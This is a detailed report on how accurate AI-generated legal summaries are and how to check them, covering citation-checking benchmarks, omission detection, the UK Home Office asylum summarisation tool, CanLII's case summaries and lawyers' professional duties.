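The simplest aid is to link each sentence of the summary to the paragraph, or the page and line, that supports it. The model can add the reference as it writes, or a program can search for the closest passage afterwards. Links save a lot of searching in depositions, since the transcripts Farzi and colleagues used ran to about 150 pages each. They cite an earlier study in which highlighting the source text reduced the time legal experts spent editing summaries and increased their trust in the system. That added trust is an advantage only if the links are right.

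A link can lead to the right passage even when that passage doesn't fully support the summary's sentence. Farzi and colleagues therefore had a model rate each reference for accuracy, coverage and sufficiency. It rated the reference for the $10 million life insurance policy as accurate and covered but insufficient, because the testimony confirmed only the amount. A lawyer who saw "$10 million" in the linked passage could easily have accepted the whole sentence as supported. Links are also more useful when they open a whole clause, because the next sentence may contain a condition.

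### Checking one claim at a time

A sentence can be partly true, so many checking systems first split the summary into single claims. "Harlow gave 12 days' notice by email, which was too short" contains three claims, about the length of the notice, the method and the court's conclusion. A model then checks whether the source supports each claim, but it can't check any claim that was lost in the splitting step.

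*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers legal questions and has this kind of check built in. One run of a model drafts the answer with citations. A second run of the same model, which can't see the first run's reasoning, labels each claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or cited to the wrong rule. In a marketing agreement, for example, the second run labelled "either party may terminate for material breach" as partly supported, because the cited clause mentioned breach but did not specify "either party".

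It labelled another claim, that the agreement does not address ownership of intellectual property, as unsupported because the cited clause was about sharing revenue. The claim may well be true, but no single clause can prove that a contract does not address a topic. Checking it means reading the whole contract, as does checking a summary for omissions.

Two annotators with legal training reviewed 148 claims without seeing the system's labels. About 80% of the system's warnings were justified, and it caught 88% of the claims that lacked full support. It was much less reliable at picking the correct one of the four labels. The warnings were more useful to readers than for automatic rewriting. When Qian and colleagues made the system rewrite any answer that failed a strict version of the check, the share of answers with the right outcome and valid citations fell from 70.8% to 48.1%.

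### Which altered claims slip through?

The closest test to checking a legal summary is PARCEL, a benchmark from *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, ICAIL 2026). It uses the short explanations that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, which are in effect one-line summaries of the case, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense".

Demir and Canbaz took 180 such explanations from real briefs as examples of style. They then had a language model write 849 accurate claims about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court and alter them to produce false or unsupported ones, for a total of 3,396 claims. For each claim, seven models received the whole decision and had to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not found". The best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time and the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, 81%.

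| How the researchers altered the claim | Average accuracy of seven models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a condition ("admissible if" to "admissible regardless of") | 97% | 98% |
| Reversed the outcome | 96% | 97% |
| Swapped a name for another in the same decision | 91% | 98% |
| Attributed the majority's holding to the dissent, or the reverse | 86% | 86% |
| Added a plausible detail that the decision does not give | 81% | 96% |
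| Claimed that the court declined to address an argument that the decision never discusses | 80% | 93% |
| Added a relevant precedent that the decision does not cite | 72% | 95% |

The models were better at noticing a contradiction than a lack of support. On average, they accepted 4.3% of the refuted claims as supported, but 15.4% of those that were not in the decision. Llama 3.3 70B raised the second average considerably by accepting nearly half of the unsupported claims. The other six models averaged about 10%, and Gemini 3 Flash accepted only 3.7%.

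Some of the remaining mistakes arose because the models relied on legal knowledge from outside the decision. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gives only the section number of the traffic law, but most of the models accepted the claim because it describes the offence correctly. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error. That seems harsh for a summary, since a lawyer might welcome the plain description, but relying on outside knowledge could also lead a model to accept a rule that the court never stated.

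These results are encouraging, with two reservations. Gemini 3 Flash extracted the original explanations from the briefs and apparently also wrote the test claims, which may have improved its results. The altered conditions also contradicted the decision outright. A summary that drops a condition, such as "the landlord may end the lease for unpaid rent", does not contradict the decision, and PARCEL did not test such omissions separately.

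### Checking citations to other cases

Checking a summary is harder when the checker must first find the case it cites. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested this with 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022 and inserted errors into half of them. The other 300 texts were statements of case holdings that language models had written for an earlier study, and the researchers checked these by hand. Of the 4,499 citations, 1,107 contained an error.

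Five models ran as agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions. The test also included Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows the share of each type of error that the two best systems found in 390 of the texts.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
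| A word or two of a quotation is wrong | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The case does not support the point | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |

GPT-5 found more errors than Claude Code, but about six in ten of its warnings were false. About three-quarters of Claude Code's warnings were justified, which gave it the best F1 score, 68.8 against 55.0. In a carefully written document with few errors, a larger share of the warnings would probably be false.

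Poor access to the law explains part of this. Page numbers for many decisions are available only in the paid databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, and about a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. CourtListener's lookup also returned nothing for 132 correct citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of these and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 also reached its limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, so a higher limit might have helped. But GPT-5 found more than ten typing errors that the people who wrote the briefs had missed.

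A checker that already has the source avoids many of these problems. The poor results for page numbers probably don't apply to deposition summaries, because a deposition transcript has its own page and line numbers. Those results do matter for a summary of a judgment that explains what earlier cases decided.

### Can a second model find what is missing?

Asking another model whether a summary leaves anything out is easy but seems to work badly. The best evidence comes from medicine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on notes of doctors' consultations. They checked the notes against the transcripts, then made a flawed copy of each by removing, adding or changing one fact.

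Across eight versions of the prompt, the judges scored the flawed copy below the original in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained added or changed material. When it lacked a fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. In practice there is no perfect copy for comparison, and when the judges saw one note at a time, no version of the prompt led them to flag incomplete notes reliably more often than complete ones. Fox and colleagues' own commercial judge did no better than the rest, which makes it less likely that they chose weak competitors. But they ran all these judges with reasoning switched off, so the judges might do better with stronger settings.

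The results improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of incomplete notes and 2.7% of complete ones. Another, which used a single prompt with reasoning switched on, flagged 36.9% of incomplete notes and 6.2% of complete ones, so it still missed nearly two-thirds of the incomplete notes. Doctors also missed most of the planted errors in an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite. When reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients, they caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, with similar results for omissions.

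A second model is more useful for deciding which positive statements to trust. In Demir's test with hidden holdings, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of the excerpts. When Demir accepted its answer only if a cheap second model agreed, the figure fell to 9.4%, but the share of excerpts sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a lawyer treats a wrong citation as ten times worse than an unnecessary review, the best setting for most pairs of models would send more than half of the excerpts to a person.

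### A list of key facts for depositions

Farzi and colleagues' tool applies the listing method to depositions. Independently of the summary, a model reads the transcript and extracts every fact that makes sense on its own, with the page and line numbers where the supporting testimony starts and ends. A model then compares the list with the summary and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing.

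The tool shows the lawyer the transcript on the left with the supporting passages highlighted, the summary in the middle and the assessment on the right. It highlights statements that lack support or cite the wrong lines, and lists missing and incomplete facts. The lawyer chooses which facts to add and makes all the edits. Another screen compares two summaries of the same deposition. Facts in both are green, facts in only one are blue or yellow, and facts missing from both appear in a separate list.

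This design is sensible, but Farzi and colleagues report no test of it. They built a prototype and show examples of its output. They do not report how many omissions it finds, how many of its warnings are false, or whether it saves lawyers time. The prototype used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the summaries and Claude 3 Haiku for the assessments, both now old models.

Such a list may also not be enough, for two reasons. If the model misses an admission when it extracts the facts, the tool won't list it as missing. And a 150-page transcript contains hundreds of facts, most of which a good summary should leave out. Farzi and colleagues plan to let users mark facts as vital, but for now a lawyer may have to search for one important omission in a long list of trivial ones.

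*OmitEHR* (2026), a system for hospital records, deals with the second problem by learning from doctors' past summaries to predict which sentences in a patient's record a doctor would include. It then flags important sentences that an AI summary doesn't cover. Two doctors reviewed its output for 25 hospital stays, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a system built entirely on language models. A legal version could probably be trained on the thousands of lawsuit histories from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, but nobody appears to have published one.

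Another approach tests whether a summary depends on a particular fact. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes that fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the same summary. If the $2 million in the settlement agreement were changed to $3 million, a summary stating $2 million should become much less likely, while one that never mentions the payment should hardly be affected. The paper tests this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. Someone has to choose the fact first, so the method can only confirm omissions a lawyer already suspects.

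### Does fetching the sources first prevent errors?

Vendors of legal research tools have tried to prevent hallucinations with retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program searches a database for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. Readers can then check the answer against those passages. But the search can fetch the wrong passages, and even when it doesn't, the model can misinterpret them.

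The best-known test of these products is now largely out of date. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, some of which the vendors had advertised as avoiding hallucinations. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. In the study's 2024 preprint, Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. The queries were research questions, for which the tools had to find the law themselves, so these figures are not error rates for summaries. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study also predates LexisNexis's Protégé and the version of CoCounsel that Westlaw released in August 2025.

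No later study appears to have repeated the test on those newer products. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that a federal appeal court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel in April 2026. This suggests that the problem persists, but a single case can't show how often it happens.

In Vals AI's October 2025 research comparison, the three legal products were on average no more accurate than ChatGPT with web search, but they scored six points higher for citing valid and relevant sources. Their databases seem to have made the answers easier to check but no more accurate.

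*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight combinations of search method and model on 317 questions about European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil law. With the best combination, which used GPT-5, 20% of the answers on data protection and 8% of those on civil law contained at least one unsupported claim. With the worst combination, nearly half of the answers did. Changing the search method while keeping GPT-5 raised the figure for data protection from 20% to 36%.

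These figures are approximate. For the best system on civil law, a stricter count, which should include only claims that the evidence contradicts, was higher than the ordinary count (17% against 8%). That should be impossible if both counts used the same judgements about each claim.

Still, small error rates add up, as they did in the chunk-by-chunk checklists. On data protection, only about 1.5% of the best system's claims lacked support, but its answers averaged 18 claims each, so a fifth of the answers had at least one unsupported claim. At the same rate, a lawsuit history with 40 claims would have about a 45% chance of at least one, if the errors were independent.

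RAG also matters less for summaries than for research. When a model summarises one judgment, the prompt usually contains the whole text, so there is nothing to retrieve. For a large case file, retrieving passages carries the same risk of omissions as selecting them first.

### What does the lawyer still have to read?

Software can now do much of the accuracy checking. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches common mistakes to the checks that catch them: a free lookup tool for invented cases, a commercial citator for overturned ones, and a careful read for real cases cited for the wrong point. The PARCEL results suggest that a model can help with that reading if it has the full decision. The table applies the same approach to mistakes in summaries.

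| Error | What software can do | What the lawyer should read |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name, date, amount or outcome | Catch most, if it checks each claim against the source | The passages behind any warnings and behind the most important figures |
| Invented case | Catch nearly all, with some false warnings | Nothing more, once a search confirms that the case exists |
| Real case cited for the wrong point | Catch many | The relevant part of the cited case |
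| Argument or dissent reported as the holding | Catch many swaps between majority and dissent | Enough of the judgment to see who is speaking |
| Overturned decision | Flag it, through a citator | The later decision |
| Dropped condition or exception | Sometimes label the claim as partly supported | The whole clause, including any exceptions elsewhere |
| Missing fact | Suggest some candidates | The documents that decide the outcome, and sometimes everything |

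The amount of reading depends mostly on the last two rows. The file in the employment case is about 225,000 words. If its summary made 40 claims, each linked to a 150-word passage, the lawyer could check every claim by reading 6,000 words, less than 3% of the file. Reading the settlement agreement and the final orders in full might add another 12,000 words, bringing the total to about 8%. The lawyer would then be able to correct most false statements and would see that the summary omits the right to reopen the case.

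It would not reveal an important fact in the other 92%, such as an admission in an early filing. A list of key facts might, but the tests in medicine suggest that such lists still miss a lot. The lawyer could also read a few other documents, chosen at random, and see whether the summary left out anything important from them. If it did, it probably left out important facts from the rest of the file too. This check may be enough when the summary only has to help someone decide whether a case is worth studying. If one missed admission could lose the trial, someone still has to read all 150 pages of the deposition.

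## What has happened where AI summaries are in use?

The best-documented use of AI summaries in legal work is in the UK, where the Home Office, the interior ministry, decides asylum claims. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview for the caseworker deciding the claim, who may not have conducted the interview. A transcript can run to 50 pages or more. A wrong decision can send someone back to a country where they face persecution.

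### The Home Office pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials held in 2024 at two offices that were available to take part. Caseworkers with summaries logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without them logged 95. The caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. This implies a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

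These times are self-reported, and the caseworkers knew they were trying out a new tool. The evaluation also doesn't mention random assignment, so the two groups may have differed in speed or experience from the start.

Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. The 23-minute saving apparently leaves out the specialists' time. In 1,000 cases, 910 usable summaries would save about 20,900 minutes, so the department would lose time overall if the specialists spent more than 21 minutes checking each of the 1,000 summaries. Twenty-one minutes is little time to check a summary of a 50-page transcript for omissions.

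The survey results come from 26 people, since the department excluded the second trial's six responses. The percentages correspond to 20 people who said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, 17 who would keep using the tool, and 11 who thought it gave the right amount of information. The summaries contained no references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time because of this. In the evaluation, 23% of users, probably six people, were not fully confident in the summaries, even though the specialists had already removed the ones they considered faulty.

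### Did the quality of decisions change?

The evaluation concludes that the tool neither improved nor worsened decisions. Assessors used Calibre, the department's quality assurance system, to review a sample of decisions, and a similar proportion passed in both groups. They did not blame the tool for any of the failures.

This finding covers only summaries the specialists had approved. It can't show what a caseworker would do with a faulty one, because the specialists had removed every summary they knew to be faulty.

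The sample was also too small to rule out a real change. The evaluation doesn't give its size, but even if the assessors had reviewed all 429 logged cases, chance could have hidden a difference of about 11 percentage points. This assumes that about half of decisions normally pass, which is realistic. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the chief inspector of borders and immigration (Tuckett, 2026), reports that 51% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to March 2025, against a target of 75%. At the department's former routine sampling rate of 3.5%, the assessors would have reviewed about 12 decisions made with a summary and three made without one.

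Calibre's data may not be reliable enough to detect a small effect. For the year to October 2025, the inspectors calculated a pass rate of 54% and the Home Office calculated 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures.

In a separate check in 2025, before the general rollout, a Home Office team found that 37 of 47 decisions to grant asylum contained insufficient evidence. The low pass rate counts in the tool's favour in one respect, because summaries should be compared with the work that hurried caseworkers actually do. A good summary might well improve some of that work, but the pilot was too small to show that either.

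### From the pilot to everyday use

If nobody screens the summaries, a 9% fault rate means caseworkers would receive 90 faulty summaries in every 1,000 cases. They would have to notice 80 of them to leave only 10 undetected.

In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. The minister responsible replied in *Asylum* (Norris, 2026) that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. The reply did not mention screening the summaries before use. According to the reply, the tool became operational on 27 April. A week before that date, Norris had answered a question about error rates by citing the pilot's figure of 9%.

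Evidence about the Home Office's live tool comes mostly from a campaign group. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* draws on ministers' answers and letters and on replies to freedom of information requests. According to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. Of these, 22% failed the first review, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second review failed that too.

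The group says error rates are now higher than in the pilot. They may be, but the department has changed what it counts as a failure. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the current rule, and the table compares it with the pilot's.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All, before use | 203 |
| Reason for failing | Inaccurate, or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a low score for factual consistency |
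| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% at second |
| Faulty summaries per 1,000 | 90 | about 220 or 150 |

The specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone can't fail a summary. A summary that omitted a claimant's account of torture in police custody would still pass if everything it did mention matched the transcript and the specialist found it useful. The live figures may therefore understate omissions. But the usefulness test may also fail some accurate summaries that would have passed in the pilot.

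Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked 0.3% of all summaries. This assumes about 70,000 summaries, from an average of 17,515 cases a month for four months. The tool ran for just over three of those months, which would make the share about 0.4%. The Home Office has not disclosed the real number of summaries, but even if it was a third of 70,000, these specialists did not check about 99% of them.

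Output has not visibly increased since the rollout. EIN reports that average monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. Staffing and priorities also affect these figures, so they don't show that the tool slowed anyone down. Tuckett found that decision-makers left at an annual rate of 42% over a recent 13-month period.

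### The legal dispute

In March 2026 Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion by three barristers. They mainly argue that it is hard to see how Home Office caseworkers save time if they read the whole transcript to confirm the AI summary, but that if they don't, they may miss evidence that the law requires them to consider when deciding a claim.

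The argument is strong but not conclusive. The Home Office says the tool helps caseworkers get to know a case, or return to one, more quickly. A caseworker who already knows the outline of a claim may read the transcript faster without skipping any of it. Reviews with a summary took 49 minutes, long enough to read about 12,000 words at 250 words a minute, which may be enough for many transcripts.

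The barristers also criticise the pilot's test of decision quality, which they take to be a comparison of outcomes. That criticism may be slightly unfair, because Calibre scores decisions for errors. But their main objection is sound, because the published evaluation does not measure whether caseworkers missed facts that the summaries left out.

The barristers also think fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants about the tool and give them the summary, according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*. The department does neither, and has said it does not need to tell claimants because the caseworker still has to review the full transcript. But claimants are the people most likely to notice that the summary has the wrong village or leaves out an arrest. Illingworth points out that they can correct the record of their interview but can't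 see the summary.

The barristers suggest replacing the summary with an index that directs the caseworker to, for example, every paragraph about torture. An index can also miss a passage, but it would send the caseworker to the claimant's own words and make checking easier than the pilot's summaries did.

A campaign group commissioned this opinion, and no court has endorsed it. The Home Office maintains that the tools only assist trained caseworkers. In late October 2026, Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relayed a report that the borders inspector was considering an investigation. The department said it had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

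Open Rights Group identifies the underlying model as GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the Home Office has not published a comparison. It has also refused to release the prompts, so outsiders can't easily compare the models themselves.

### CanLII's summaries of Canadian law

In Canada, AI summaries are available to anyone who looks up a case on CanLII, a free legal database founded by the Federation of Law Societies of Canada. CanLII had nearly 23 million visits in 2025, according to The Law Foundation of Ontario's *Leveraging AI for understanding the law* (2026). Its readers range from busy lawyers to people representing themselves who have never read a judgment. Each summary is labelled as AI-written.

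The summaries developed from Lexum's CatLII pilot and keep its links to the judgment and its division into facts, issues and reasons. In *Lexum pilot project using AI to summarize cases expands* (Sobowale, 2023), Lexum's Pierre-Paul Lemyre says that hallucinations won't be an issue because the model works from the text of the decision. That was too confident, since the deposition summary that misdescribed a $10 million policy as life insurance also came from a model that had been given the source.

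The same article gives the program an accuracy rate of 90%, without explaining what the figure measures, who checked the summaries or how many they read. It could mean that 90% of summaries contain no errors, which would leave 100 faulty ones in every 1,000. If it means that 90% of statements are correct, the error rate is much worse, because a summary with 20 statements would contain two errors on average.

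Lexum was well placed to produce a better figure. It chose four appeal courts for the original pilot because their decisions already had human summaries to compare against. In June 2024, *AI-Powered Analysis for Nunavut Legal Information on CanLII* (Lemyre, 2024) listed a national impact assessment for the end of that year. Neither the comparison nor the assessment seems to have led to published accuracy results.

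Lemyre also acknowledged in 2023 that the program had trouble with complicated cases. It worked better on judgments that raised no more than two or three legal issues. With more, it sometimes mixed up the issues or left some out. If an appeal court decides four issues and the summary covers only three, a lawyer researching the fourth might see the summary and move on to another case.

The service has grown quickly since then. In June 2024 it covered about 224,000 documents from four provinces. Lexum's *New Bilingual AI-Generated Summaries Added to Case Law and Legislation Collections* reports more than 950,000 summaries from its latest projects, including about 504,000 of federal decisions. Lexum says that newer models and prompts have improved how the summaries handle references, legal language and the names of parties, but gives no error rate. A 10% error rate would mean more than 95,000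 faulty summaries, though the true number may be much lower because the models have improved.

A user study in December 2025 found that people mainly valued CanLII's AI summaries for deciding whether a document was worth reading. They also trusted CanLII's AI more than general AI tools, partly because it links to the official text. The study is evidence of how people use the service, but it can't measure accuracy, because a reader who rejects a case after reading a bad summary may never find out that the summary was wrong.

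Even so, the case for imperfect summaries is much stronger here than in asylum cases. Nobody was going to pay lawyers to summarise hundreds of thousands of old decisions, so the realistic alternative was often no summary. The bilingual summaries also let people who search in French find decisions that exist only in English. A reader who opens the judgment can correct most mistakes, and a lawyer who misses one relevant case may find another that makes the same point.

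The risk grows when someone relies on a summary instead of the decision, which a person without a lawyer might do more readily than a professional. Lexum reports that the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal has also used the summaries in a pilot to help produce its headnotes. Court staff would presumably revise the text first, but a headnote then carries more authority than a summary labelled as AI-generated.

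### A trial with judges in Québec

Courts have published few detailed results, and most of these do not concern summaries. One of the better reports, the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), covers a 98-day trial from December 2025 to March 2026. In it, 22 volunteer judges used nine AI assistants for tasks such as revising and translating text and finding legal provisions. The assistants had no automatic access to case files, and the court did not allow them to draft judgments or interpret the law.

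The court tested the assistants on 90 questions it had written. Writing and translation scored between 9.3 and 9.8 out of 10, and legal research between 7.8 and 9.0. The assistant that checked citations produced a hallucination during the test. Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 89% wanted to keep using the tools, and no judge reported that AI had influenced a decision.

These results don't show whether a judge can rely on a summary of a case file, although some judges found that the assistants could make summary tables with references. The summary of results gives no figure for time saved.

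Midway through the project, a Microsoft update changed how the assistants behaved, and the team had to test everything again. This is the most useful finding for other organisations, because an error rate measured once, in a pilot, may soon apply to a system they no longer use. The Home Office faces the same problem, since it also runs its tool through Microsoft.

No law firm or small claims court appears to have published both an error rate for its AI summaries and the time spent checking them.

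### Do professionals notice the mistakes?

The Home Office and CanLII both rely on the reader to catch errors. There seems to be no published experiment measuring how many planted errors professionals notice in legal summaries. In the medical study of AI-drafted messages, doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If caseworkers did no better, they would miss 60 to 68 of the 90 faulty summaries in every 1,000. This is only an illustration, because a caseworker who reads the full transcript is more likely to notice a mistake than someone who reads only the draft.

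According to Illingworth, the Home Office inbox where caseworkers can report bad summaries received seven reports in four months. If the tool produced even 20,000 summaries in that time and 15% were faulty, that would be 3,000 faulty summaries. Illingworth rightly warns that voluntary reporting always misses cases. A caseworker may spot an error, ignore the summary and carry on without reporting it. The small number of reports is therefore weak evidence, and the department can't use it to show that the summaries are good.

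In the pilot, the department interviewed 11 caseworkers, and none felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. They could have been influenced without noticing, for example if they missed a fact because the summary made a passage seem unimportant and they skimmed it.

The pilot may also have made its users too confident in the live tool. They saw only summaries that a specialist had checked and approved, so their trust was fairly reasonable. The same trust would be riskier now that most summaries reach users unchecked.

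Working conditions make careful checking harder. Of the 252 decision-makers who answered the inspector's 2025 survey, 84% said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level. Those who left typically did so after about 11 months, so many of the people checking summaries have little experience. The inspectors also found that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. A rule that caseworkers must read everything is weak protection when they are short of time, although these findings don't prove that they skip transcripts.

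The Home Office could test, without risk to claimants, whether caseworkers given AI summaries stop reading the transcripts and whether that affects their decisions. It could put known errors and omissions into some summaries of closed cases, ask caseworkers to decide the cases again, and record which transcript pages they open. The barristers recommend keeping a similar record for live cases.

### Is the time saved worth the checking?

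Illingworth argues that the 23 minutes come from time spent reviewing the transcript, so the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces that review. This overlooks that a summary could help someone read the transcript faster, but the department does need to measure how much of the review the summary replaces. Getting to know a case faster is a real saving, but skipping pages of evidence isn't, because it shifts part of the burden to the claimant and, if there is an appeal, to the tribunal. The barristers cite a press report that each asylum appeal costs about £4,000.

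The cost of extra appeals could cancel out the saving even if mistakes were rare. Saving 23 minutes on each of 1,000 cases would free about 383 hours, worth about £15,300 if a caseworker's time costs £40 an hour, an assumed figure. Four extra appeals would cost £16,000. Nobody knows whether the summaries cause extra appeals or prevent some, and a larger sample is needed to judge value for money, according to the Home Office's evaluation.

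In earlier trials, the Australian assessors expected Llama 2's summaries to create more work, and the Clearinghouse's writers spent longer with their 2022 system than they usually did without one. Both systems were much weaker than current models. But the people in those trials judged the whole job, including corrections, whereas the Home Office timed only the part the tool was designed to shorten.

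The same gap can affect official forecasts. In June 2026 the UK's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, predicted that AI would save the Ministry of Justice thousands of days of staff time, as Civil Service World's *Lammy* (2026) reports. To test such a prediction for summaries, the ministry would have to subtract the hours staff spend checking and correcting them and the hours courts spend on any remaining mistakes.

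## Who may rely on an AI summary, and who answers for its errors?

Lawyers may generally use AI summaries, and the Barreau du Québec, the province's bar, lists condensing meeting records among the useful applications of generative AI. But a lawyer who relies on a summary remains responsible for the result. Professional rules therefore don't allow a model to replace a lawyer in the strongest sense, by taking over that responsibility.

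### What does a lawyer still have to do?

The main national guidance in the United States is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024). It is advisory, but it interprets the model rules of conduct on which nearly every state bases its own. In the invented employment lawsuit, the employer must pay $2 million and the workers may reopen the case if it pays late. Suppose a partner in a law firm asks a junior lawyer to summarise that file with a language model. Four of the duties in the opinion matter most:

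- Confidentiality: the lawyers must find out what the tool does with the file before anyone uploads it. If the tool learns from what its users enter, they need the client's informed consent, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.
- Competence: they must understand roughly what the tool can and can't do, and check its output as closely as the task demands.
- Supervision: the partner must set rules for using such tools and make sure that the junior follows them.
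- Honesty to the court: suppose the summary omits the right to reopen the case, and the lawyers tell a judge that the settlement ended the dispute for good. They must correct that statement once they learn it is false.

Some tribunals are stricter about confidentiality. According to an analysis in Law360, British Columbia's Health Professions Review Board prohibits giving an AI tool any part of the record. That rule seems to exclude even a model running on the law firm's own computers. The Canadian International Trade Tribunal bars lawyers from entering third parties' confidential information into such tools.

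Courts differ on whether the lawyers must disclose the summary. Canada's Federal Court expects a declaration in the first paragraph of any litigation document that includes AI-generated content, according to the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Canadian Guidelines Regarding Trial Lawyers Use of AI* (2026). A lawyer who pasted the summary into a brief would have to declare it, but one who only read it while preparing probably would not. Manitoba's Court of King's Bench may expect disclosure in both situations, because its direction, quoted in Mach's *Canadian Lawyer survey* (2026), covers any use of AI in preparing the material. In England and Wales, a representative who uses AI responsibly usually does not need to mention it, according to the judicial guidance quoted in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*.

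### How much checking does a summary need?

Formal Opinion 512 gives the example of a lawyer who uses a model to summarise a large number of long contracts. The lawyer need not read every contract afterwards if they had already tested the model on a smaller set, compared each summary with its contract, and found the summaries accurate.

This is sensible for a batch of similar documents, and it would expose a tool that often leaves things out. In the Vals test, the best product missed more than two required facts per summary, so a lawyer who closely read a handful of the documents would probably have noticed. A small test is much less likely to catch rare errors. If a tool drops an important condition from one contract in 20, a lawyer who tests it on 20 contracts has a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong. The lawyer would need 59 faultless summaries in a row to be 95% confident that the rate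 was below one in 20. The result can also go out of date, as the Superior Court of Québec discovered when a Microsoft update changed its assistants midway through the trial.

The example doesn't apply well to a single case file. The settlement agreement may be the only document of its kind, so a lawyer can't check a few filings and assume that the rest are summarised equally well.

Most of the court rules that Mach describes also focus on accuracy. British Columbia's Court of Appeal holds people responsible for the "authenticity and accuracy" of what they file, and Saskatchewan's Court of King's Bench adds reliability. Nova Scotia's Court of Appeal also includes completeness. The difference could matter if a chronology gets every date right but omits a crucial meeting. A lawyer who filed it in British Columbia might comply with the directive's wording, though perhaps not with the general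 duty not to mislead the court.

Proposed US rules have a similar gap. Demir reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Under a Texas proposal, anyone signing a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Neither proposal would clearly cover a summary of evidence that omits an admission.

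Canada's Office of the Commissioner for Federal Judicial Affairs tells users of one AI tool to compare its summaries with the full text. A lawyer who follows this advice literally still has to read all of it, so the summary can make the reading easier but cannot replace it.

### What do courts tell judges?

Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reports a survey by Northwestern University researchers in which 60% of 112 US judges used at least one AI tool, and just over 22% used one weekly or daily. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that some early adopters use generative AI to help summarise lengthy filings. A judge interviewed for ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* often uses it to summarise transcripts for settlement conferences.

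US guidance is fairly permissive. Texas Bar Practice's *Potential Judicial Uses for AI or Generative AI* (2025) lists searching and summarising depositions, exhibits, briefs, motions and pleadings among potential uses, as long as the judge keeps the authority to decide.

The first guidance for judges in England and Wales, issued in December 2023, accepted that AI could help with summarising but did not recommend it for legal research or analysis (Torys, *Is AI judging me?*). The judiciary revised the guidance in April 2025 and again later that year. *Judicial AI Guidance Update Shows Caution Still Prevails* (Savill, Vandercruyssen and Evans, 2025) describes the later revision as another cautious step. Summarising is easier to separate from analysis for a witness statement than for a judgment, because a summary of a judgment has to distinguish the holding from *obiter dicta*, which is legal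 analysis.

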